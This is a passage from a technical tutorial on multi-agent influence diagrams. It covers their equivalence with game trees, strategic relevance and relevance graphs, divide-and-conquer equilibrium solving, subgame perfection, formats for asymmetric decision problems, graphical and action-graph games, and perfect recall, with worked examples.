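Hammond and colleagues call an influence diagram and a game tree equivalent if each player's policies in the diagram correspond to that player's strategies in the tree, and corresponding profiles give every player the same expected utility. They prove that converting a diagram into a tree, or a tree into a diagram, produces an equivalent game. Koller and Milch had already shown that the first conversion preserves the payoffs.

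The two formats therefore have the same Nash equilibria, because whether a player can gain by switching policies depends only on the available policies and their payoffs, which are the same in both. For example, the firm's rule of hiring 2/5 of graduates is part of an equilibrium in both the tree and the diagram. Trembling-hand perfect equilibria also carry over in both directions.

The conversions do not preserve every missing arrow. If we turn the hiring diagram into a tree and back, the procedure draws an arrow to the firm's utility from everything that comes earlier, including university. The new diagram represents the same game, and the firm's payoffs still do not depend on education, but a reader now has to compare the numbers to find this out. The table for the firm's utility also grows from four entries to eight.

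### Finite games without binding agreements

The standard definition covers games with finitely many players and variables, where each variable has finitely many values. Representing a price that could be any real number, or a game that repeats forever, requires extending the definition or approximating the game.

Koller and Milch propose multi-agent influence diagrams for noncooperative games, in which players cannot make binding agreements. The players need not be opponents. Hammond and colleagues, for example, use one to represent an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share a goal that only the human knows, so the robot has to infer it from the human's actions.

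In the hiring game, the lack of binding agreements can rule out an outcome that is better for both sides than either equilibrium. With 20% hard workers, the total payoff is 4 if nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone, but the firm gets −1. Suppose the payoffs are in money, and every worker could sign a contract to pay the firm 2 after getting a job. The firm would then get 1 on average and each worker would get 3. Without an enforceable contract, a worker who already had the job would keep the money, and a firm that expected this would not make the offer.

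A modeler can still make a contract part of the game by adding to the diagram a decision about whether to sign and a penalty in the worker's utility for failing to pay. If the penalty is greater than 2, a worker who has signed will pay out of self-interest. The modeler cannot leave the contract out and assume that the players will keep their promises.

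## Which decisions depend on which

In the hiring game, the firm's best rule depends on the worker's rule and the worker's best rule depends on the firm's, so we had to find both at once. But in the story of Alice and Bob, Bob sees whether his tree is sick before he decides whether to pay for a tree doctor, so he can choose without knowing how likely Alice was to poison the tree. Koller and Milch give a test that detects such cases from the graph alone, and an algorithm that uses them to split a large game into smaller ones.

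### Strategic relevance

Decision B is strategically relevant to decision A, and A relies on B, if changing only the rule at B can make an optimal rule at A stop being optimal.

This definition needs one refinement. For the customer who inspects an internet service before buying, "always buy" is an optimal rule if the provider always offers high quality, but not if the provider switches to low quality. The customer could instead have used the rule "buy only if quality is high", which is best whatever the provider does. Hammond and colleagues therefore use a version of the definition that allows for poor choices in situations that had no chance of arising.

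The graphical test follows from what makes a rule optimal. Suppose a player at decision A has made observations o. The player should choose the option a that maximises

Σ over utility nodes U of Σ over values of U's parents of U(parents) × P(parents | a, o)

where the first sum covers only the player's own utility nodes downstream of A, because the choice cannot affect any others. The payoffs are fixed, so the rule at B can matter only by changing the probabilities P(parents | a, o). As with the tables of a Bayesian network, we can check this by giving B an extra parent that represents its rule:

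1. Add a new parent to B.
2. Treat A and everything the player sees at A as observed.
3. Use d-separation to look for an open path from the new parent to one of the player's own utility nodes downstream of A.

If there is such a path, B is s-reachable from A. Koller and Milch prove that the test is sound, meaning that A never relies on a decision that is not s-reachable from it. They also prove it is complete in the same sense as d-separation. If B is s-reachable from A, then A relies on B for some choice of probabilities and payoffs on that graph.

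The test uses only the arrows, so it can find an open path even in a game where A does not rely on B. For example, a firm that profited from every worker, hard-working or lazy, would hire everyone whatever the workers did.

### Why seeing a choice may not be enough

The story of Alice and Bob has these arrows:

- poison → sickness
- sickness → doctor
- sickness and doctor → death of the tree
- poison and doctor → patio
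- poison, death of the tree and patio → Alice's utility
- doctor and death of the tree → Bob's utility

The test gives a different answer for each decision:

- **Calling the doctor** relies on neither of Alice's decisions. Poison can affect the tree's death only through the sickness, which Bob sees, and the patio does not affect his utility.
- **Building the patio** relies on Bob's rule, even though Alice sees whether the doctor came. The doctor's visit is a collider between Bob's rule and the sickness, so observing it opens a path from his rule through the sickness to Alice's utility. A visit tells her more if Bob calls the doctor only for a sick tree than if he calls every year.
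- **Poisoning the tree** relies on both other decisions, since both come later and affect Alice's utility.

Koller and Milch also describe a simple card game with this kind of collider. The first player looks at a card and decides whether to bet. The second player sees the bet but not the card, and decides whether to match it. Suppose the card is equally likely to be high or low. If the second player matches a bet, they lose 2 against a high card and win 2 against a low one. If they fold, they lose 1.

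| First player's rule | Chance of a high card after a bet | Value of matching | Value of folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet only with a high card | 100% | −2 | −1 |
| Always bet | 50% | 0 | −1 |

The second player should fold in the first case and match in the second, although the bet looks the same in both. They need to know the first player's rule to work out what they can infer about the card from the bet. The hiring game has the same structure, with temperament as the card and university as the bet.

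Koller and Milch compare the card game with four other small games:

| Game | Does the first player's decision rely on the second's? | Does the second player's decision rely on the first's? |
|---|---|---|
| The second player sees the first's choice, and there is no hidden card | Yes | No |
| The second player sees only a result of the first's choice, but nothing else about that choice affects their payoff | Yes | No |
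| Neither sees the other's choice, and both choices affect both payoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Neither sees the other's choice, and the second's choice does not affect the first's payoff | No | Yes |
| The card game | Yes | Yes |

Whether one decision relies on another therefore depends on more than who moves first and what each player sees. In the fourth game, the players move at the same time, but the first player can choose without considering the second.

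### Adding the rules to the graph

A relevance graph has a node for each decision and an arrow from B to A if B is relevant to A. Koller and Milch, among others, draw these arrows the other way round. Building the graph means running the test for every decision, which takes time at most proportional to the square of the number of nodes in the diagram.

Hammond and colleagues make the extra parents in the test permanent. In their mechanised graph, every variable has an extra parent, which represents the rule for a decision and the table of probabilities or payoffs for any other variable. More arrows then show which tables and rules a player needs to know when choosing a rule. In the hiring game, these are:

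- share of hard workers → firm's rule
- firm's payoffs → firm's rule
- worker's payoffs → worker's rule
- worker's rule → firm's rule
- firm's rule → worker's rule

The last two arrows form a cycle, although the original diagram has none. For any one applicant, education comes before the job offer, and the offer cannot change the education. But each side's best rule depends on the other's. A solution must therefore be a pair of rules in which each is best given the other, which is called an equilibrium. Like the earlier pair of variables that copied each other, a cycle of rules can have several solutions.

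The share of hard workers has no arrow to the worker's rule, because workers know their own temperament. The share affects how common each temperament is, but not what is best for a worker who has it. It can still affect the worker's rule indirectly, by changing the firm's rule.

Which arrows are necessary depends on how one defines a rational choice. If a rule only has to give the highest average payoff, the set of acceptable rules depends on the share of lazy workers, because when there are none, any instruction for lazy workers does equally well. For this looser standard, Hammond and colleagues use a broader test that also counts a table or rule as relevant if it can change the probabilities of what the player observes.

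### Solving a game in pieces

If the relevance graph has no cycles, we can solve the decisions one at a time, starting with one that relies on no others. If it has cycles, we can solve the decisions in each cycle together. Koller and Milch's divide-and-conquer algorithm does this by finding the graph's strongly connected components, which are the largest groups of decisions in which a path of arrows leads from each decision to every other. A decision outside any cycle forms a group by itself.

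The arrows between groups cannot form a cycle, since the groups in it would then be a single group. There is therefore always an order in which each group comes after the groups it relies on. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every decision an arbitrary rule that uses each option with some positive probability.
2. Take the next group in the order and keep all the rules outside it fixed, so that only the decisions in the group remain.
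3. Convert this smaller game into a game tree and find an equilibrium with a standard solver.
4. Replace the group's arbitrary rules with the equilibrium rules, and return to step 2 until no groups remain.

Some of the fixed rules in step 2 are still arbitrary, but they cannot affect the solution because the group does not rely on them.

For example, suppose a poisoned tree gets sick with probability 0.8 and an unpoisoned one with probability 0.2. A sick tree dies with probability 0.5 if the doctor comes and 0.9 otherwise, and a healthy tree always survives. Bob gets 10 if the tree survives and pays 2 for the doctor. The patio is worth 6 to Alice if the tree dies and −2 if it survives, and poisoning the tree costs her 1. The algorithm solves the three decisions in this order:

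1. **Doctor.** If the tree is sick, calling the doctor is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to Bob and not calling is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. If it is healthy, calling is worth 8 and not calling is worth 10. Bob should call only if the tree is sick.
2. **Patio.** A visit from the doctor now tells Alice that the tree is sick, so the patio is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2. Without a visit, the tree must be healthy and the patio is worth −2. Alice should build only if the doctor came.
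3. **Poison.** Poisoning the tree is worth 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6 to Alice, and leaving it alone is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. She should poison it.

The result of step 2 would change if Bob called the doctor every year. An unpoisoned tree would have only a 10% chance of dying after a visit, so the patio would be worth 0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.2. Alice would build only if she had poisoned the tree.

The algorithm solves the patio decision second, although it comes last in the story, so the algorithm does not simply follow time backwards. Working backwards from the ends of the game tree fails at the first step, because Alice cannot tell whether the tree is sick when she decides about the patio.

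### Where the proof uses perfect recall

The algorithm ensures that no player can gain by changing their rules within a single group. But a player with decisions in several groups, such as Alice, might gain by changing rules in more than one group at once. Koller and Milch rule this out by assuming perfect recall, meaning that players forget nothing.

What a player remembers from an earlier decision blocks every path from that decision's rule to the utilities downstream of a later decision. A player's decision therefore never relies on that player's earlier decisions.

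If a player changes several rules at once, we can restore the original rules one at a time, starting with the last decision changed. Its original rule was optimal before the changes and still is, because the remaining changes are all at earlier decisions, on which it does not rely. Restoring it therefore cannot lower the player's payoff. The same is true at each step, so the combined change could not have raised the payoff. Koller and Milch use a similar argument for whole groups of decisions.

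This argument can fail if a player forgets earlier decisions. Suppose a player chooses between a left and a right button twice, and doesn't remember the first choice when making the second. Pressing left twice gives a payoff of 2, pressing right twice gives 1, and any other combination gives 0. If the plan is to press right twice, changing either press alone lowers the payoff to 0, but changing both raises it to 2. However, sufficient recall, a weaker condition than perfect recall, is enough for the algorithm.

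### Thirty-four plots along a road

Koller and Milch tested the algorithm on their example of landowners along a new road. Each owner's decision relies on the decision across the road and the one directly to the south. It does not rely on the decision to the north, because the owner has already seen what was built there. That building may reveal how suitable the northern neighbour's land is, but the suitability of that land, unlike the card in the card game, does not affect the owner's payoff. Each group therefore contains the decisions of two owners facing each other, and the algorithm solves the groups from south to north.

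In the experiment, each plot had three possible types of land and three possible buildings. Even with four plots, the game tree has 3^8 = 6,561 leaves. Standard solvers that list every combination of pure strategies need a much larger table. Each of the two southern owners can be in 27 situations, one for each combination of their own land and the two buildings to the north, and so has 3^27 pure strategies. Each of the two northern owners sees only their own land and so has 3^3 pure strategies. Together the four owners have 3^60 combinations, or about 4.2 × 10^28. Koller and Milch print 4.7 × 10^27, which is about 3^58 and does not match their formula.

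With 34 plots, the game tree has 3^68 leaves, or about 2.8 × 10^32. The algorithm found an equilibrium in about an hour and 21 minutes by solving 17 small games instead of one large one. The tree for a pair of plots has to split on only six variables: the two types of land, the two buildings to the north and the two decisions. It therefore has at most 3^6 = 729 leaves, however long the road is.

The savings depend on the groups being small. If every owner could see only their own land, each decision would also rely on the one to the north, and the whole road would form a single group. The algorithm would then have to solve the entire game at once, as it does in the hiring game. Koller and Milch leave open whether one can also exploit structure within a group.

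### Agents that learn together

Relevance graphs are also useful when nobody calculates an equilibrium. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. If each learns separately, its best rule may keep shifting as the others learn. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) connects this problem to cycles in the relevance graph. It likens the usual remedy, training the programs together, to solving a strongly connected component as a single unit.

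The paper's alternative is to guide one agent by adding a node that signals a desired pattern of behaviour to it and rewarding it for following the pattern. In the paper's diagrams, the relevance graph then has no cycles, so the guided agent can settle on a rule and the others can adapt to it.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a navigation task and on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. In Hanabi, the guided agent learned a convention that human players use. With this guidance, agents that learned separately did about as well in the navigation task as agents trained together, and as well or better in Hanabi. Guiding every agent gave similar results on the main task but often failed to produce the desired pattern.

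These results fit the analysis of the relevance graph, but they do not prove that removing the cycle caused the improvement, because the convention itself contains useful human knowledge about how to coordinate. In another comparison, agents that received the extra reward without the added guidance module also learned the pattern but did worse on the main task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires an accurate diagram of how the agents affect one another, which can be hard to draw for a realistic system.

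### Subgames and empty threats

The relevance graph can also help to rule out implausible equilibria. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, two driverless taxis choose between waiting outside an expensive hotel and a cheap one next door. The second taxi sees where the first has stopped. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the first taxi's payoff first:

| | Second at expensive hotel | Second at cheap hotel |
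|---|---|---|
| First at expensive hotel | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |
| First at cheap hotel | 3, 5 | 1, 1 |

There are three equilibria in pure strategies:

| First taxi's choice | Second taxi's plan if the first is at the expensive hotel | Second taxi's plan if the first is at the cheap hotel | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | Cheap | Expensive | 5, 3 |
| Expensive | Cheap | Cheap | 5, 3 |
| Cheap | Expensive | Expensive | 3, 5 |

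In the third equilibrium, the second taxi threatens to stop at the expensive hotel whatever the first taxi does, which keeps the first taxi away from that hotel. But if the first taxi stopped there anyway, the second would get 2 by carrying out the threat and 3 by going to the cheap hotel. The second equilibrium has a similar flaw, because if the first taxi stopped at the cheap hotel, the second would get 1 by following its plan and 5 by going to the expensive one.

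Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection to exclude such equilibria. It requires the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. In a game tree, a subgame starts at a single node, includes everything after it and does not split any information set. The taxi game has one subgame for each choice by the first taxi, plus the whole game. Only the first equilibrium is subgame perfect.

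Hammond and colleagues define subgames of a diagram by relevance instead. A part of the diagram can form a subgame if it meets two conditions:

- It contains every variable whose rule or table is relevant to one of its decisions.
- If it contains two variables, it also contains everything on any directed path between them.

A subgame is a part of the game with the variables outside it fixed at particular values. In the taxi game, the second taxi's decision does not depend on the first's, so the second taxi's decision and utility form a subgame for each choice by the first taxi. These subgames match the ones in the game tree.

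A diagram can also have subgames that the tree lacks. Hammond and colleagues change the hiring game so that the firm cares only about whether a worker has a degree. The firm still cannot see temperament, so each of its information sets contains a node for a hard worker and one for a lazy worker, and no smaller part of the tree can be a subgame. But temperament no longer affects the firm's payoff, so the diagram shows that we can solve the firm's decision separately for graduates and non-graduates.

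As a result, subgame perfection can exclude more equilibria in the diagram than in the tree. Suppose the firm gains 3 by hiring a graduate, loses 2 by hiring a non-graduate and gets nothing by rejecting anyone. In one equilibrium, the firm rejects everybody and nobody goes to university. This equilibrium is subgame perfect in the tree, because the tree's only subgame is the whole game. It is not subgame perfect in the diagram, because the firm would do better to hire a graduate if one applied. Hammond and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of a diagram is also subgame perfect in the corresponding tree, but this example shows that the reverse is not always true.

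The empty threat can still be ruled out in the tree. Trembling-hand perfection excludes it in both formats, because a few workers would go to university by mistake and the firm would want to hire them.

A subgame of a diagram can leave out later decisions, whereas a subgame of a tree must include everything that follows its starting point. If a later decision does not affect an earlier player's utility, we can solve the earlier decision without considering the later one. Hammond and colleagues give an example in which the diagram has four subgames smaller than the whole game and the tree has none.

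Games with perfect recall always have at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues find such equilibria with a version of the divide-and-conquer algorithm that solves each subgame for every value of the variables outside it, and they have released it as open-source software. In the original hiring game, subgame perfection rules out neither equilibrium, because the whole diagram is the only subgame. The firm's and the worker's decisions rely on each other, and the firm also needs to know the share of hard workers.

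## Where game trees and other graphs describe a problem better

In the hiring game, every course of play has the same three steps. A diagram suits such a game because each step can have its own node. But in many problems, early events determine which later steps happen. Poole and Zhang give the example of a bank that asks loan applicants whether they own their home, and asks only the owners about its value. A tree can leave the second question off the branch for tenants, but a diagram has a single node for the home's value, which needs an entry for tenants too.

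Problems like this are asymmetric. Bermejo, Díez Vegas and Luque Gallego (2018), in *Decision analysis networks*, distinguish three kinds of asymmetry:

- **Domain asymmetry:** earlier events limit the possible values or options of a later variable.
- **Information asymmetry:** earlier events determine whether the decision maker observes a variable.
- **Order asymmetry:** the decision maker can take some decisions in more than one order.

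*A symbolic algebra for the computation of expected utilities* (2016) also distinguishes variables whose options vary from variables that may not occur, such as the value of a tenant's home. In *Decision analysis networks* (2014), Díez, Luque and colleagues argue that almost all real decision problems are asymmetric, especially those in which someone can pay for more information. This is an earlier report on the same work as the 2018 paper.

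### An oil well with an optional test

Suppose the oil wildcatter's seismic test is no longer free, and she can either pay 6 for it or do without it. The other numbers stay the same. Her decision tree is:

- don't test
  - don't drill: 0
  - drill
    - oil: 100
    - no oil: −50
- test, with a positive result
  - don't drill: −6
  - drill
    - oil: 94
    - no oil: −56
- test, with a negative result
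  - don't drill: −6
  - drill
    - oil: 94
    - no oil: −56

The tree has nine end points. Testing is worth 26 − 6 = 20 and not testing is worth 10, so she should pay for the test.

In an influence diagram, the test result also needs the artificial value "no test". The four variables then have 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations of values. Twelve are impossible, such as a positive result without a test. In six of the other twelve, the wildcatter does not drill, so her profit is the same with or without oil. The tree merges these six into three end points, so it has nine in total.

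The dummy value also enlarges the tables. The test-result table grows from four entries to 12, and all eight new entries are 0 or 1. With ten optional tests, the rule for a final decision has to cover 6^10, or about 60 million, combinations of choices and results, although only 3^10 = 59,049 can occur. *Solving Asymmetric Decision Problems with Influence Diagrams* (2013) shows that asymmetry also causes unnecessary computation when solving an ordinary diagram. It proposes a small extension that expresses the asymmetry and a top-down solution method.

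### Trees inside the nodes

Smith, Holtzman and Matheson (1993), in *Structuring Conditional Relationships in Influence Diagrams*, observe that many analysts prefer decision trees for highly asymmetric problems. They keep the graph of the influence diagram but describe the distribution at each node with a small tree, called a distribution tree. For the test result, it could be:

- not tested: no result
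- tested
  - oil: positive 0.8, negative 0.2
  - no oil: positive 0.2, negative 0.8

This tree has five entries instead of 12, the same kind of reduction as for the house with air conditioning. A similar tree at a decision node can list the options available in each case. Poole and Zhang credit this work with introducing context-specific independence to influence diagrams.

Distribution trees make a diagram more compact but no easier to read, because they do not change the graph. The graph still has an arrow from oil to the test result, and a reader cannot see that this arrow has no effect when the wildcatter skips the test.

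Other formats show the asymmetry in the graph. *Representing and Solving Asymmetric Bayesian Decision Problems* (2013) proposes an asymmetric influence diagram, whose graph shows how earlier events change the later problem. *A New Method for tackling Asymmetric Decision Problems* (2015) uses chain event graphs, which start from a tree and merge points where the rest of the problem is the same. Suppose the seismic test is sometimes inconclusive, with the same probability whether or not there is oil. After an inconclusive result, the chance of oil is still 40%, so the wildcatter faces the same choice as if she had not tested, apart from the test fee. If the graph subtracts the fee when she pays it, the two branches can share everything that follows.

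Solving such a graph does not require the arrow reversals that Shachter's algorithm uses on an influence diagram. But its events must appear in the order the decision maker learns about them, so someone must first calculate the chance of oil given each result, as for an ordinary decision tree.

### Decisions in no fixed order

*Unconstrained influence diagrams* (Jensen and Vomlelová, 2013; first published in 2002) describes a king who must set three tasks for a man who wants to marry his daughter: killing a unicorn or a dragon, spending a night in a tomb or a haunted tower, and swimming a river or climbing a mountain. The king can set the tasks in any order. He can also retire or start a war at any time, except that he cannot start a war after retiring. He cannot agree to the marriage until the man has faced all three tasks.

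An ordinary influence diagram would need artificial decisions such as "what to do first", and these would make the diagram very large. An unconstrained influence diagram leaves out the arrows that would fix the order and draws a double circle around each chance variable that the king can observe. He can observe such a variable once he has made every decision among its ancestors. For example, he learns how the man fares in the tower only after sending him there.

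A strategy must now specify which decision to take next as well as which option to choose, and both can depend on what the king has learned. If the man flees from the dragon, for instance, the king might give up on having him as a general and retire before setting the next task.

To find the best strategy, Jensen and Vomlelová draw a second graph of the possible orders. Two facts keep this graph small. Delaying a free observation never helps, so the king should make each one as soon as he can. Swapping two consecutive decisions, or two consecutive observations, does not change the expected utility, so they can be grouped. The algorithm then works backwards through the graph, and where several orders are possible, it records the one with the highest expected utility in each situation.

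Jensen and Vomlelová's program solved the king's problem in 30 seconds. When there were no constraints on the order of decisions, it took eight minutes for nine decisions and ran out of memory for ten. In this worst case, the graph of orders has about 2^n nodes for n decisions, and each node needs a table with up to about 2^n entries.

A diagram that leaves the order open still needs dummy values. The wildcatter's test result becomes observable once she decides whether to test, even if she decides against it, so its node needs the value "no test".

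### Restrictions and revelations

Díez and colleagues propose decision analysis networks, which address all three kinds of asymmetry. In their main example, a doctor can run any of several tests before choosing a treatment. She can run each test once, in any order, and sees each result immediately.

An ordinary influence diagram would need a decision and a result for each step. With three tests, each decision has four options (one of the tests, or stopping) and each result has three values (positive, negative or none), so three steps have (4 × 3)^3 = 1,728 combinations. Only 79 sequences of tests and results are possible. A decision analysis network has one decision and one result for each test, with no arrows between those decisions.

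It represents the asymmetry with two kinds of mark on the arrows:

- A **restriction** lists pairs of values that cannot occur together. If the doctor does not order a blood test, its result can be neither positive nor negative, so the result does not exist.
- A **revelation link** lists the values of the parent that reveal the child. Ordering the blood test reveals its result.

A restriction can also remove only some options. In another of the report's examples, a company decides what kind of nuclear reactor to build, and a bad test result rules out the advanced design but leaves other choices open.

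These marks make the graph harder to learn to read. Readers can no longer tell what an arrow means from the type of node it points to. An arrow can represent a causal influence, a dependence of utility, the order of decisions, a revelation or a restriction, and some arrows combine several of these meanings. The software that Díez and colleagues provide distinguishes the meanings with colours and short cross-lines.

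Díez and colleagues define the meaning of a network by converting it into a decision tree. For the oil well with an optional test, the conversion works as follows:

1. Split on the decision to test, because it comes before the decision to drill.
2. On the "don't test" branch, delete the test result. On the "test" branch, split on the result, because testing reveals it.
3. Split on whether to drill, and then on whether there is oil.

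This tree has 12 end points because it splits on oil even if nobody drills. Merging the three pairs with equal payoffs leaves the nine end points of the original tree. If several decisions could come first, the conversion adds a decision about which to take first. The conversion puts decisions that reveal information before those that do not, so the doctor chooses the treatment after deciding about the tests.

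According to Bermejo and colleagues, every influence diagram has an equivalent decision analysis network. Díez and colleagues designed decision analysis networks while working on a lung cancer diagnosis problem, and report that nobody had used the earlier formats for asymmetric problems in a real application. They consider their format the most natural for such problems. This is a judgement about convenience, since an ordinary influence diagram can also express the doctor's problem if the modeler accepts the dummy values.

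### Limits on the available actions

Sometimes only the options vary. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, handle this case with explicit constraints. In their structural causal decision models, each decision D has a function Γ_D, which gives the set of allowed actions for every combination p of the parents' values. A decision rule π_D must satisfy

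π_D(p) ∈ Γ_D(p) for every p

Their example is a consumer who lives for two periods and cannot borrow. Suppose she starts with 100 in the bank, earns 20 in each period and gets 5% interest. She can spend at most 120 in the first period, and the amount she spends then limits what she can spend in the second. If she spends 90, the 30 she saves grows to 31.5, and with her second-period income of 20 she can spend at most 51.5.

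A standard influence diagram gives the decision the same options in every situation. To keep a decision maker from spending more than is available, the modeler could add a large penalty for overspending, redefine the options as shares of the money available, or attach a formula to the decision that constrains the options. The constraint is more direct and also works when the amounts can be any real number, but the arrows do not show what it rules out. It also does not allow decisions to come in any order. Benthall and Lujan model a single decision maker and leave games to future work.

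### Can a diagram be larger than the game tree?

Koller and Milch warn that a naive diagram can be exponentially larger than a lopsided game tree. Hammond and colleagues (2021) write that a diagram "need never be bigger" than the tree. The claims are compatible because they assume different ways of storing the numbers.

In one game, two players alternate for up to 20 turns. On each turn, the player either takes a pot of money, which ends the game, or passes. The game tree has 21 end points, one for each turn on which a player could take the pot and one for the case in which both players always pass.

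A naive diagram has a decision node for each turn, with arrows from all the earlier decisions, and a utility node for each player with all 20 decisions as parents. Each utility table has 2^20 = 1,048,576 entries. The rule for the last decision has to cover 2^19 = 524,288 situations, although the last player gets to choose in only one of them, the one where everyone has passed.

Hammond and colleagues assume that the diagram stores its numbers in trees instead of tables. A tree for a player's utility can first split on whether someone took the pot on the first turn, then on the second turn, and so on. This tree has 21 entries, as many as the game tree has end points. They write that a diagram stored this way needs at most as much space as the game tree and often exponentially less.

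The graph is the same in both cases. Every decision has an arrow to every later decision and to both utility nodes, so the arrows don't show that taking the pot ends the game. That information is only in the small trees inside the nodes. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that game trees are sometimes better suited to asymmetric problems.

A modeler can also avoid the large tables by choosing better variables. One way is to add a chance node after each turn that records whether the game is still going. Each decision then needs only the latest of these nodes as a parent, because if the game is still going, everyone must have passed. Each player can also have a separate utility node for each turn, whose parents are that turn's decision and whether the game was still going before it. Each of these utility tables has at most four entries, so the two players need fewer than 160 payoffs. The graph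 also shows that the past matters only through whether the game is over.

Blum, Shelton and Koller (2011), in *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games*, likewise write that "with care" one can construct a diagram no larger than a given game tree. They add that the conversion is less natural when the tree is unbalanced. The pot game shows why, because someone has to work out what the new nodes should record. Even then, the diagram includes decisions for turns that never happen, whereas each branch of the tree stops when the game ends.

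### Payoffs that depend on a few neighbours

Other formats represent payoffs more compactly. Suppose 20 shops each decide whether to open on Sundays, without knowing what the others will do. A full payoff table has 2^20 entries for each shop, or 20,971,520 in all. If each shop's profit depends only on its own choice and those of three neighbours, each shop needs a table with only 2^4 = 16 entries, or 320 in all.

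A graphical game represents this structure. Littman, Kearns and Singh define it in *An Efficient Exact Algorithm for Singly Connected Graphical Games* as an undirected graph with a node for each player, and a payoff table for each player that covers only the actions of that player and the players linked to it. Any game can be written this way by linking every player to every other, but then the tables are as large as before.

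Blum and colleagues apply the idea to a version of the road example in which all the landowners build at the same time. With 20 owners and three kinds of building, each owner needs a table of at most 3^4 = 81 entries, covering their own plot and its three neighbours, instead of 3^20 (about 3.5 billion).

An undirected link does not show which player affects the other. If an airport's noise affects a hotel but the hotel does not affect the airport, the airport's table still has to include the hotel's choice. Blum and colleagues therefore also allow arrows, which run from a player to the one they affect.

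A missing link between two players means only that neither player's action directly affects the other's payoff. Suppose three shops stand in a row, and each is linked only to its immediate neighbours. The first shop's best choice depends on what the second does, and the second's depends on what the third does. The first shop may therefore have to consider what the third will do, although the graph has no link between them.

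One can turn any graphical game into a multi-agent influence diagram by giving each player a decision node with no parents and a utility node whose parents are the decisions that affect that player. For the 20 shops, the diagram needs the same 320 payoffs, so the graphical game is no more compact, though it is easier to draw.

A graphical game leaves out what players know and when they move. In the game between the internet provider and its customer, letting the customer inspect the service before buying changed the equilibrium, but both versions have the same graph of two linked nodes. We could make the customer's actions plans, such as "buy only if quality is high", but then only the names of the actions would show what the customer knows. The number of plans also grows very quickly, as it did for the landowners, who had 3^27 pure strategies each.

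### Payoffs that depend on how many people choose the same thing

Sometimes only the number of players who choose an action matters, not which players they are. If a shop's profit depends on its own choice and on how many of its three neighbours open, its payoff table needs only 2 × 4 = 8 entries instead of 16. Game theorists call this property anonymity. A graphical game's links cannot show it, because they show only who affects whom.

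*Temporal Action-Graph Games* (Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Pfeffer, 2012) describes 20 cars approaching a tollbooth with three lanes. A driver's payoff falls as more cars choose the same lane. Every driver can affect every other driver's payoff, so if they all choose at once, a graphical game has to link every pair of drivers. It then needs a table of 3^20 payoffs for each driver, or about 70 billion in total.

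An action-graph game has a node for each action instead of one for each player. Each player chooses one of the nodes available to them, and each node has a count of the players who chose it. An arrow from one action to another means that the count at the first affects the payoff from choosing the second. The tollbooth needs three nodes, one for each lane, and an arrow from each lane to itself. Each lane needs a payoff for every number of cars from 1 to 20, which makes 60 payoffs in all.

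This format uses two kinds of structure. The first is anonymity, meaning that only the number of cars matters. The second is context-specific independence, because a driver who chooses the left lane does not care how many cars are in the other two.

Each payoff is attached to an action node, so two players who choose the same node get the same payoff. If lorry drivers dislike queues more than car drivers do, the modeler can give the two groups separate nodes for the same three lanes and draw arrows between the two nodes for each lane. In this way, an action-graph game can represent any game in which everyone moves once and at the same time, but the savings shrink as the players differ more.

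### Adding time and information

Suppose the cars arrive in four waves of five, and each driver can see how many cars from earlier waves are in each lane. An action-graph game cannot describe this, so Jiang and colleagues introduce temporal action-graph games, in which players move over a series of time steps and the counts accumulate. Each decision has a fixed time and a list of what the player observes beforehand, which can include counts, earlier decisions and chance variables. Each action has a payoff function for each time step.

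Describing the tollbooth now takes at most 3 × 4 × 20 = 240 payoffs. In a direct multi-agent influence diagram, the utility of a driver in the last wave depends on all 20 decisions, so that driver's utility table alone has about 3.5 billion entries. Jiang and colleagues show that their format can represent any multi-agent influence diagram in the same amount of space, but that converting in the other direction can make the description exponentially larger.

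Extra nodes can again prevent this growth. After each car, we can add a node for each lane to record the lane's running total. Each total depends only on the previous total and the latest driver's choice, so its node has two parents. Jiang and colleagues prove that a diagram with such nodes is at most polynomially larger than the temporal action-graph game. As with the pot of money, the influence diagram can be compact, but the modeler has to find the right variables.

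The running totals also speed up calculation. Jiang and colleagues measured how long it took to calculate expected utilities for 100 random strategy profiles in tollbooth games with three lanes and five cars per wave:

| Method | Largest game before memory ran out |
|---|---|
| Standard algorithm without running totals | 1 wave |
| Standard algorithm with running totals | 5 waves |
| New algorithm that works forward in time | At least 20 waves |

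The new algorithm took about 21 minutes for 14 waves, roughly as long as the standard algorithm with running totals took for five waves. These times are for evaluating strategies already chosen, and finding an equilibrium requires many such evaluations.

Temporal action-graph games also make it easier to describe some kinds of information. In another example, two ice cream vendors set up on a beach each day and stay there. A new vendor knows about earlier stands only if they are at or next to the place where the vendor lives, so whether a vendor learns about an earlier decision depends on what that decision was. In an influence diagram, an arrow from the earlier decision would reveal it wherever the stand was. A temporal action-graph game can let each vendor observe only the number of stands at those nearby locations.

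However, the graph of actions does not show the times or observations, which are in separate lists. For the tollbooth, it has the same three nodes and three arrows whether the cars arrive in one wave or four, and whether or not the drivers can see the lanes. To apply d-separation or find out which decisions rely on which, one first has to convert the game into a Bayesian network or an influence diagram.

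Counts can also leave out information that matters. A driver who sees four cars in the left lane does not learn which drivers chose it. If one of the drivers is known to have inside information about delays, the modeler must list that driver's decision as a separate observation.

The format also does not remove the asymmetry in the wildcatter's problem. Each decision has a fixed time and a fixed set of actions. If drivers could wait for the next wave instead of choosing a lane, each driver would need a second decision, and drivers who had already chosen a lane would need a dummy action for that decision.

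## Players who forget

Ordinary influence diagrams assume **perfect recall**, and so does Koller and Milch's divide-and-conquer algorithm. An agent has perfect recall if we can order its decisions so that each decision and all its parents are parents of every later decision.

The condition requires a great many links. Suppose a farmer gets one new test result before each decision. The first decision has one link, from the first result. The second has three, from both results and the first decision, and the third has five. In total, n decisions need n² links. If every result and every decision has two values, the last rule has to cover 2^(2n−1) situations:

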